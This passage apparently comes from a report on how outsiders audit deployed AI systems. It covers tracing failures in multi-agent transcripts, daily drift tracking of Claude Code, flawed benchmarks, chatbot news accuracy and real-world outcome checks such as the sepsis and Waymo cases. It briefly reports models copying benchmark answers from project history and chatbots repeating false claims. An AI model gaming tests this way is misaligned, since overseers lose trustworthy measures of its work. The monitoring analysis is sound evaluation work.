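Steps 2 and 6 are both decisive, because a Planner that investigated the £1,000 would have found the wrong invoice. The answer is defined as the earlier decisive step, which is the Searcher's at step 2.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and other tools. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these transcripts have at most ten steps. The other 58 transcripts have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand.

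Three experts divided up the transcripts and recorded which agent was responsible, which step was decisive, the reason, and whether they were sure. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure.

The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, or went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. These are the scores when GPT-4o did not know the right answer to the original question:

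| Strategy | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole transcript helped to identify the agent at fault, probably because blame depends on what all the agents did. On short runs, every strategy found the failed step less often than guessing would. Knowing the task's correct answer raised the step-by-step strategy's score on those runs to 25.5 per cent, but someone investigating a real failure may not have that answer. On the longest transcripts, all three strategies almost never found the step.

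The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each strategy correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A business with dozens of failed runs could therefore learn which agent to fix first, even if it could not trust the verdict on any one run.

### Following an error to its source

Later methods give the model more than the transcript. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the tools' specifications, any written policy and the transcript so far to generate constraints that each step should satisfy. Each constraint has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping agent reports 11 available T-shirts, and a constraint tests that number against a recount from the tool's output. In the server example, a constraint could require every invoice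 to carry a date in the right quarter, and step 2 would violate it. Code checks the constraints that concern definite values, and a language model checks the rest. A judge model then reads the transcript and the list of violations.

Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs they had labelled themselves. On customer-service tasks with a written shop policy, the judge's step accuracy rose from 29.9 to 42.7 per cent with the violations. On Magentic-One runs, which have no such policy, it rose only from 32.6 to 36.4 per cent. The cheaper version of the method cost 18 cents per transcript, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

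A violation can also be real without being the cause of the failure. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned everything else around the file. The method attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, but the block was only a later symptom of the wrong assumption.

FALAT, a method from Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, tries to separate causes from symptoms:

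1. It describes how the agents should solve the task, without looking at the intermediate steps, so that the agents' own mistaken reasoning does not influence the description.
2. It lists suspicious steps and labels the links between them. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
3. It drops steps whose effects never reach the final answer and keeps the three most likely candidates.
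4. It applies a *counterfactual test*, which asks whether correcting a candidate would be enough to recover the expected answer, and then re-examines the neighbouring steps.

In the server example, step 3 looks like the mistake because its total is wrong, but it only builds on step 2. FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0 per cent of the short Who&When runs and 29.1 per cent of the long ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also used links between steps, found it in 37.3 and 17.0 per cent with the same underlying models.

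*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reached 52.7 per cent on the short and long runs together. Its method also maps how information passes between steps, and traces each suspected error backwards and forwards. In one failed run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The method correctly chose step 16 as the point of failure.

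The links accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers hid them from the final judge but gave it the same candidate steps and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. Even the full method found the right step in only 17.2 per cent of transcripts with 33 steps or more.

### Tracers that learn from examples

Other researchers train a model to find the failed step. Labelled failures are scarce, so they often generate them. For example, *StepFinder* (2026) describes prompting a language model to rewrite failed runs, keeping the question and team but changing the root cause, which produced over 4,000 training transcripts.

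Several recent tracers use the internal activations of a model that reads the transcript. This requires access to the internals of the reading model but not of the agent that failed, so an outsider can use an open-weight model to read a closed agent's transcript. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen model named the right step in 12.7 per cent of short runs when they asked it directly. A simple classifier trained on the same model's activations found it in 47.6 per cent, so the activations evidently contained information that the model did not use in its answers.

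In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network on a reader model's activations, using about 1,500 failed runs and 1,000 successful ones. The network scored 45.4 per cent on the short Who&When runs and 33.3 per cent on the long ones. AgenTracer, an earlier tracer trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs, scored 37.3 and 20.7 per cent.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step $i$ a score $S_i$ for how poorly it fits patterns common in those runs. Later steps can score higher than the original mistake because they inherit its effects, so SOAP passes some of their score back:

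$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ measures how much attention the reader model pays to step $i$ when it processes the later step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the later steps' scores to pass back. Suppose that in the server example, step 6 scores 0.7 and step 2 scores 0.5. The steps that depend on step 2 have a weighted average score of 0.6, and the one step that depends on step 6 scores 0.2. If $\gamma$ is 0.6, the new scores are 0.86 for step 2 and 0.82 for step 6, so SOAP now correctly picks step 2 as the cause.

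On short runs, passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. On long runs, it raised accuracy by about one point, to 34.5 per cent. The method still needs some labelled runs, because the researchers used them to choose $\gamma$ and other settings.

A tracer can also learn from successful runs alone, which are easier to collect. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on fewer than 100 successful runs to predict how a reader's activations develop over a run. The method flags the steps that depart furthest from the prediction. When it flagged three steps per run, the labelled step was among them in 45.1 per cent of Who&When runs. But when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues made it choose a single step, it was right in only 16.7 per cent of short runs and 10.1 per cent of long ones. Its advantage is that it takes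 a few milliseconds per transcript once the activations are available.

### Which scores can be compared

All the scores in this table are for naming the exact step on Who&When.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 strategy, GPT-4o without the answer | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
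| Best newer model, simply prompted | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The last row comes from Zheng and colleagues, who gave the task to five recent commercial models without any special method. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones. Much of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better models. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have used only 63 short and 28 long test runs, so 39.3 per cent is 11 correct answers out of 28, with a margin of error of about 18 points. SOAP's score on long runs has a similar margin. The order of the last few rows could easily change with more data.

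Deng and colleagues compare methods more fairly by running eight of them on all 184 transcripts with the same model, GLM-5.2. Reading the whole transcript scored 17.9 per cent, going step by step 27.2, binary search 31.5, AgentRx 38.6 and their own method 52.7, so better methods help even when the model stays the same. But if answers within three steps of the label count as correct, their method scores 71.7 per cent and reading the whole transcript 68.5. Someone who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway gains little from the more elaborate method, at least on short runs, where three steps either way can cover most of the transcript.

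Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, contains 12,326 runs in which researchers planted the error, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Scores on it are much higher, but they measure how well a method finds planted errors. ReCast scored 91.4 per cent after training on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned what planted errors look like. Scores for simple baselines also differ between papers. A baseline that reads the whole transcript scored 21 to 33 per cent in Jin and colleagues' tests and 68 to 72 per cent in Deng and colleagues' tests, which used different models and a different selection of runs.

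AgentRx's results on its own benchmark can't be compared with any of these, because Barke and colleagues look for the first error from which the agents never recover. In one Who&When run, the labelled error was a failed attempt to read a file with a web browser. Barke and colleagues found that the agents had recovered from it by switching to a different tool, and that a made-up file path later ruined the run.

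### When there is no single decisive step

Even experts often disagree about which agent or step caused a failure. In Who&When, each annotator was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that before discussion, the annotators of another benchmark, TraceElephant, had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final labels are unanimous only because the annotators talked until they agreed. A tracer that names a different step from the label may have found a defensible alternative. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats disagreement between annotators as information to keep.

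Some of the disagreement comes from the definition. In step 1 of the server example, the Planner did not say which year's invoices it wanted. If that counts as a mistake, the earliest decisive error moves from the Searcher to the Planner. The definition also fails when two errors are each enough to ruin a run. If the Searcher had found the wrong June invoice and the Calculator had then made an unrelated addition error, correcting either mistake alone would still leave a wrong answer, so no step would be decisive.

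Runs often contain more than one error. Barke and colleagues counted 295 errors in 44 Magentic-One runs, although the agents recovered from some of them. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, though they test their method mainly on single steps. Yeh and colleagues don't require that correcting an error would make the run succeed. In their own data, they label every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

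Knowing the step where an agent failed may also be of little help in deciding which part of the system to repair. In a fifth of the Magentic-One failures, the critical problem was a safety policy or an outside access restriction that blocked the agents. In a third of the customer-service failures, the agent lacked information it needed from the user. AgentRx can sort failures into categories like these, but it chose the right category only 46 to 66 per cent of the time.

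### Rerunning the failure

The Who&When labels are experts' judgements about whether fixing a step would have saved the run, and in Deng and colleagues' method a language model makes a similar judgement. Because the corrected run never happened, only *counterfactual replay* can test these judgements. The investigator restores everything to its state just before the suspected step, substitutes a correct action and lets the agents continue.

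One successful replay proves little, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The investigator should also rerun the original version from the same point. Suppose 17 of 20 runs succeed with the correction and 8 of 20 succeed with the original mistake. The correction raises the success rate from 40 to 85 per cent, which is good evidence that the step mattered. The 8 successful runs with the mistake also show that it did not make failure inevitable.

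Yeh and colleagues point out that replay requires an environment that can be simulated again from any step, and such an environment is usually unavailable. Websites change, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. If an outsider uses a hosted model, the provider may also have replaced it since the failure. An investigator can suggest a cause from a transcript, but needs a working copy of the system and its environment to confirm it.

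### Searching many transcripts

Outsiders with thousands of transcripts first have to find the ones worth tracing. Commercial platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse record and display each step and tool call, but Huo and colleagues note that developers rarely turn what they see into automated tests. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lets people search transcripts by meaning, for example by asking whether an agent ever looked up the answer to a test online. A language model reads the transcripts and returns the passages it judges relevant, which a person still has to read.

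Such reading can show that the agent did not fail at all. Anthropic's guide to testing agents reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company found that the grading rejected answers such as 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the researcher fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95 per cent.

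Attribution benchmarks do not test whether a tracer can recognize a run that the grader wrongly marked as a failure, because every run in them has failed. A tracer that always picks the most suspicious step will pick one even in a wrongly marked run. An investigator should therefore check that the final answer was wrong before looking for the step that caused the failure.

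## Repeated tests of live AI services

The most direct way to learn whether a service has got worse is to give it the same tasks every day and count how many it completes, as the programmer does with her forty old bugs. Several organisations now publicly run similar tests, using coding tasks or questions about the news. Their results are often noisier than readers would expect from the headlines, and some of the failures they count are caused by faults in the test.

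### A daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model developers, runs a tracker that tests Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It built the tracker after Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that faults had degraded Claude's answers. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker automatically gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. It also grades the answers automatically and records the share solved, along with tokens, cost, running time and tool calls.

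MarginLab says it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best current model, according to a description quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It runs them through the command line without a harness of its own, so the tracker can detect faults in Anthropic's harness as well as in the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows that the harness can affect scores. GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's own coding product than in a bare-bones harness, by 4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 25 per cent for GPT-5.

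The tracker compares the pass rate over the last day, week and month with a baseline, and raises an alarm when the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. It treats each run as independent, with a fixed chance of passing. The table compares the tracker's published thresholds with those calculated under this assumption for a pass rate of 56 per cent.

| Period | Runs | Published threshold | Calculated threshold |
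|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

The weekly and monthly thresholds are a little too easy to cross. At that pass rate, each check has about a 7 or 8 per cent risk of a false alarm instead of 5 per cent, and repeated checks increase the overall risk.

### How much a four-point fall shows

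In early 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54 per cent over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58 per cent. If 58 per cent is exactly right, the fall measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.58-0.54}{\sqrt{0.58\times 0.42/655}} \approx 2.1,$$

just past the 1.96 needed for significance. A single day tells much less. A drop to 50 per cent on one day's 50 runs is twice as large but only about 1.1 standard errors, which chance produces all the time.

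The result also depended partly on luck. By the formula used earlier for rare failures, the tracker would need about 1,200 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real four-point fall. With 655 runs, it would miss a fall of that size nearly half the time.

But the baseline is itself a measurement. If MarginLab measured it with $n_0$ runs, the standard error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{n_0}+\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{655}}.$$

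With a baseline of 1,400 runs, the same four-point fall is 1.7 standard errors, and with 655 it is 1.5, so neither would count as significant. With the 655-run baseline, the fall can never exceed 2.1 standard errors, however long the tracker continues. To detect it with 80 per cent power, the tracker would need about 2,400 runs before the fall and 2,400 after it.

However, the coin-toss model may exaggerate the noise if the 50 tasks are the same each day. Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of them, never solves 12, and solves the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58 per cent, but only the 18 uncertain tasks vary, so the four-point fall becomes 3.4 standard errors when measured against a known baseline. The coin-toss model may also understate the noise, because overloaded servers can spoil many runs on the same day, which means those runs are not independent. Results broken down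 by task and by day would show which effect is larger.

A member of the Claude Code team responded to the finding by saying that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This confirms that there was a fault, but the fault probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the pass rate. About 150 of the 655 runs took place on those three days, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by 17 or 18 points to lower the average by four.

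More runs would help, but they are expensive. MarginLab estimates that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's API prices, and it uses a monthly subscription instead. At those prices, 1,200 runs would cost $2,400 to $3,600.

Upgrades complicate the baseline further. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown sets each model's baseline at its median pass rate over its first 14 days, which is about 54 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 65 per cent for Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.6's baseline were used for both, Opus 4.7 could lose ten points and still score above it. But a fault present from the day of release becomes part of the baseline. Brown sells a service for switching between models, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they drift.

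### What the tracker showed in spring 2026

Anthropic later confirmed three faults in Claude Code: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less between tool calls. The trade site LeadDev dates them to 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026. These faults were a natural trial of the tracker, which did poorly. Its status still read "nominal" while users were complaining. An informal summary, *Claude Regressions*, reports that from March onwards the tracker's average fell from 57 to 55 per cent. Reliably detecting a fall that small would take about 4,800 runs, or more than three months of daily tests.

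Anthropic's internal tests missed the faults too. According to InfoQ (2026), they were too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality that the change to the system prompt caused. Anthropic reversed that change after four days, which was enough time for 200 runs of MarginLab's tracker. If the drop was three points on the tracker's scale, 200 runs had about a 14 per cent chance of revealing it.

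InfoQ adds that the bug of 26 March appeared only in stale sessions, which a user had left and come back to. A benchmark that starts each task afresh and works straight through would probably never trigger it, however many times it ran. Together with the sample size problem, this made the "nominal" status very weak evidence against the users' complaints.

### When the test is at fault

A coding agent fails a benchmark task if its program fails the tests, but the benchmark itself can be faulty, and the pass rate doesn't separate those faults from the agent's mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares a program's output with a stored text ending in a blank line, so a program that prints the right answer without the blank line fails. In another example, the instructions tell the agent to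 search a project's history with a tool that isn't installed.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had examined the 27.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

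MarginLab uses a selected subset of the tasks, which may be better or worse than the full set. Impossible tasks lower the tracker's score by the same amount every day, so they don't cause a decline, but they make a real one look smaller. If 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, an overall fall from 58 to 54 per cent would mean a fall from 83 to 77 per cent on the others.

A test that lets models copy the answers can show a false decline in performance. The news site The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied the answers from the projects' recorded history. If an update to Claude Code blocked access to that history, the pass rate would fall even though the agent repaired software as well as before.

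Wang and colleagues use two AI agents to look for faulty tasks. The first collects each task's instructions, files and tests. The second, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks for faults in the instructions, the computing environment and the grading. It rates how serious a gap is by estimating whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, could reliably write something the tests would accept. It must cite the file that supports each finding. Some audits also include records of agents attempting the task, which expose faults that appear only when the software runs.

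The audit found major faults in 25.7 per cent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2 per cent, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2 per cent. In SWE-Bench Pro, it flagged 85 of the 731 tasks for major faults and another 142 for minor ones. The combined 31 per cent is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two audits may have flagged different tasks.

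Reviewers judged 73 per cent of 56 major findings fully correct and 91 per cent at least partly correct. The agent also misses faults. Using an earlier Claude model, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of another coding benchmark repaired independently of the audit. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent, but this is weaker evidence that the findings are correct, because removing tasks that models tend to fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty.

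Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment with one another. In one science benchmark, the instructions required drugs to be given as chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grading script checked for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects of this and other kinds, all of which several rounds of human review had missed.

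Experts had separately identified 24 problems in 50 biology tasks. The best single model exactly matched 13, and five models together matched 20, for less than $15. The pooled models also produced 383 findings, many of them repeats, minor points or warnings that did not match any of the experts' corrections. A person still had to sort them, which took under an hour for the unmatched ones. In one task, all five models flagged that the reference solution silently left out two samples, which the experts had not recorded as a problem.

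### Chatbots and the news

Programs can grade code by running it, but judging whether a chatbot has represented a news story fairly is hard to automate. The two best-known checks of chatbots' answers about news therefore rely on people to grade them.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study run with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The BBC had carried out a smaller study earlier that year. According to AIB's summary, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

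Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent. The headline figure depends a good deal on one product. It also counts missing attributions and invented facts together. Broadcasters have a stake in how assistants credit their work, and journalists may judge sourcing more strictly than readers would.

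The study was repeated to see whether the assistants had improved. The EBU report found some improvement, but says its results, which come from many broadcasters, are not directly comparable with those of the BBC's first study. The figures date from October 2025, and all four products have changed since.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests more often. Its researchers ask the leading chatbots questions based on ten claims from its catalogue of provably false claims. They did this monthly at first and now do it quarterly. A chatbot fails if it repeats the claim as true. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a failure rate of 35 per cent in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before.

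The title of beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* is accurate but omits an accompanying fall in refusals. The article quotes NewsGuard as reporting that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Neither | 51% | 65% |
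| Repeated the claim, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

If every response in the third row was a correct rebuttal, the chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both increases to developers' decisions to have chatbots answer more questions and search the web. Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a falsehood.

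NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a failure rate of more than 28 per cent across 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard uses claims that are currently in the news, which keeps the test relevant and stops developers from preparing for it. But a new set of claims may be easier, so it is hard to tell whether 28 per cent is an improvement on the earlier 35 per cent. NewsGuard also tests every chatbot on the same ten claims, so even hundreds of answers cover only a small sample of falsehoods. It ran the audit again in May 2026.

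Rankings of individual chatbots are even less certain. NewsGuard first published them in September 2025, with the results of its August audit. The Decoder reports that Claude failed 10 per cent of the time in that audit and Gemini 16.67 per cent. Those percentages fit three and five failures in 30 answers. The 95 per cent intervals would be roughly 3 to 26 per cent for Claude and 7 to 34 per cent for Gemini, so chance could easily explain their order.

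Results also depend on the choice of questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster designed with two NewsGuard researchers, using 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, but some of the AI summaries in search engines did worse. The chatbots may have improved since January, or the questions may have been easier. Both tests use topics chosen because false claims about them are circulating, so neither measures how often chatbots are wrong about the news in general.

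### Easy questions, every time

A daily pass rate can stay the same while the service fails on different tasks each day. Consistency matters more than the average to a user who needs one task to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of consistency that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The test has 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

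The researchers group each model's answers across repeated attempts and variants, then compare how often it gets at least one answer in a group right with how often it is consistently right. The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every group, but were consistently right in only 85.8 per cent of groups on average. Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

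A small error rate alone would produce most of that gap. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. The consistency score is still useful because it shows how the error rate affects someone who relies on the model repeatedly.

Google DeepMind also makes Gemini, so its exam is not an independent check of Gemini. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4 per cent and that Gemini 4 Neon came third. But how the researchers chose the questions could affect the ranking. They kept an original question only if at least one of five older models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If newer models inherit their predecessors'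 weaknesses, the exam targets the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models more than those of OpenAI's.

Because of the same filter, the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Google DeepMind has published about a fifth of the questions, roughly 109, and outsiders can put these to a live service as often as they like. The rest are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

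## Comparing AI decisions with independent records

Some deployed AI systems make decisions about events that other people record anyway. A hospital's files show whether a patient developed the illness that an AI model predicted, and a camera on a school bus shows whether a driverless car stopped. An outsider who can match decisions to such records can measure how often the system is wrong in real use, without a judge model or the questions written for testing that benchmarks like Google DeepMind's use.

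### Matching each decision to an outcome

In *outcome linkage*, the investigator lists the system's decisions with their times, finds the outcome of each in a record that the developer does not control, and calculates the error rates. These rates depend on several choices the investigator makes.

The result of the comparison depends partly on what the investigator counts as one decision. A model that scores a hospital patient every 15 minutes produces 384 scores in a four-day stay. The investigator can count each score as a decision, or count the whole stay as one decision that is positive if any score crossed the alarm threshold. The same model usually looks worse when judged by the stay, because a long stay gives a healthy patient many chances to set off a false alarm.

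The time window also matters, because an alert after the doctor has made the diagnosis is no use, and one a week before the illness may be a coincidence.

Outcomes can also be missing. If the system raises no alert for a patient who goes home and then falls ill at another hospital, its decision will look correct in the first hospital's records. If people check only the cases the system flagged, they can't calculate its sensitivity.

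### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example is a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it from Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) linked the scores from Epic's sepsis model to the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the stays divided as follows.

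| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model's sensitivity was 33 per cent and its specificity 83 per cent. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and about one alert in eight was correct. The alerts also gave doctors little new information, since only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not already received timely antibiotics.

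The usual measure of such a model is its *discrimination*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the illness higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had told its customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

The choice of unit explains part of this gap. Discrimination rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the unit was the individual score and the test was whether sepsis followed within 4 to 24 hours. The definition of the outcome probably explains more. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors started to treat it, and the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A model built this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

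Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. When they used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

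Epic disputed the first study but later changed the model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures come from the original model at one hospital, so they are weak evidence of how the revised model performs elsewhere.

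### When the alert changes the outcome

Sepsis alerts are meant to change what doctors do, and this distorts the records that an investigator needs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if nobody intervened, and that the model flags 60 of them. Its sensitivity is 60 per cent. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 20 of those 60, the 20 prevented cases are recorded as false alarms. The records then contain 80 cases of sepsis, 40 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity falls to 50 per cent.

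The bias can also make measured sensitivity too high, because doctors may test flagged patients more thoroughly and so miss fewer cases among them. If the alerts prevent no cases, but doctors overlook half of the 40 cases that the model did not flag, the files again show 80 cases. The model flagged 60 of these, so its measured sensitivity is 75 per cent.

A hospital can avoid both problems by storing the model's scores for a while without showing them to anyone, or by choosing at random which patients' alerts staff will see. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomized alerts from Epic's model in this way for 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. Patients whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. A model with poor discrimination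 can evidently still help if a hospital builds a good routine around it. Outsiders can seldom use either method, because both need the hospital's cooperation.

### Bus cameras and driverless taxis

Cameras that film traffic offences largely avoid this problem, because the car has already passed the bus or stopped before anyone reacts to the footage. In Austin, Texas, such cameras repeatedly recorded the same failure by Waymo's driverless taxis.

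Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The Austin Independent School District put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software from the camera company, BusPatrol, detects possible violations, according to a district police chief in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. People then verify them, with the company's staff discarding the doubtful ones and the district's police deciding whether to issue citations for the rest.

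The Austin school district's cameras had recorded Waymo's cars passing its buses before anyone checked the footage. The district's bus drivers had not reported a problem, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its footage only after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Atlanta incident also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the investigation.

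Waymo explained the failure in December, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

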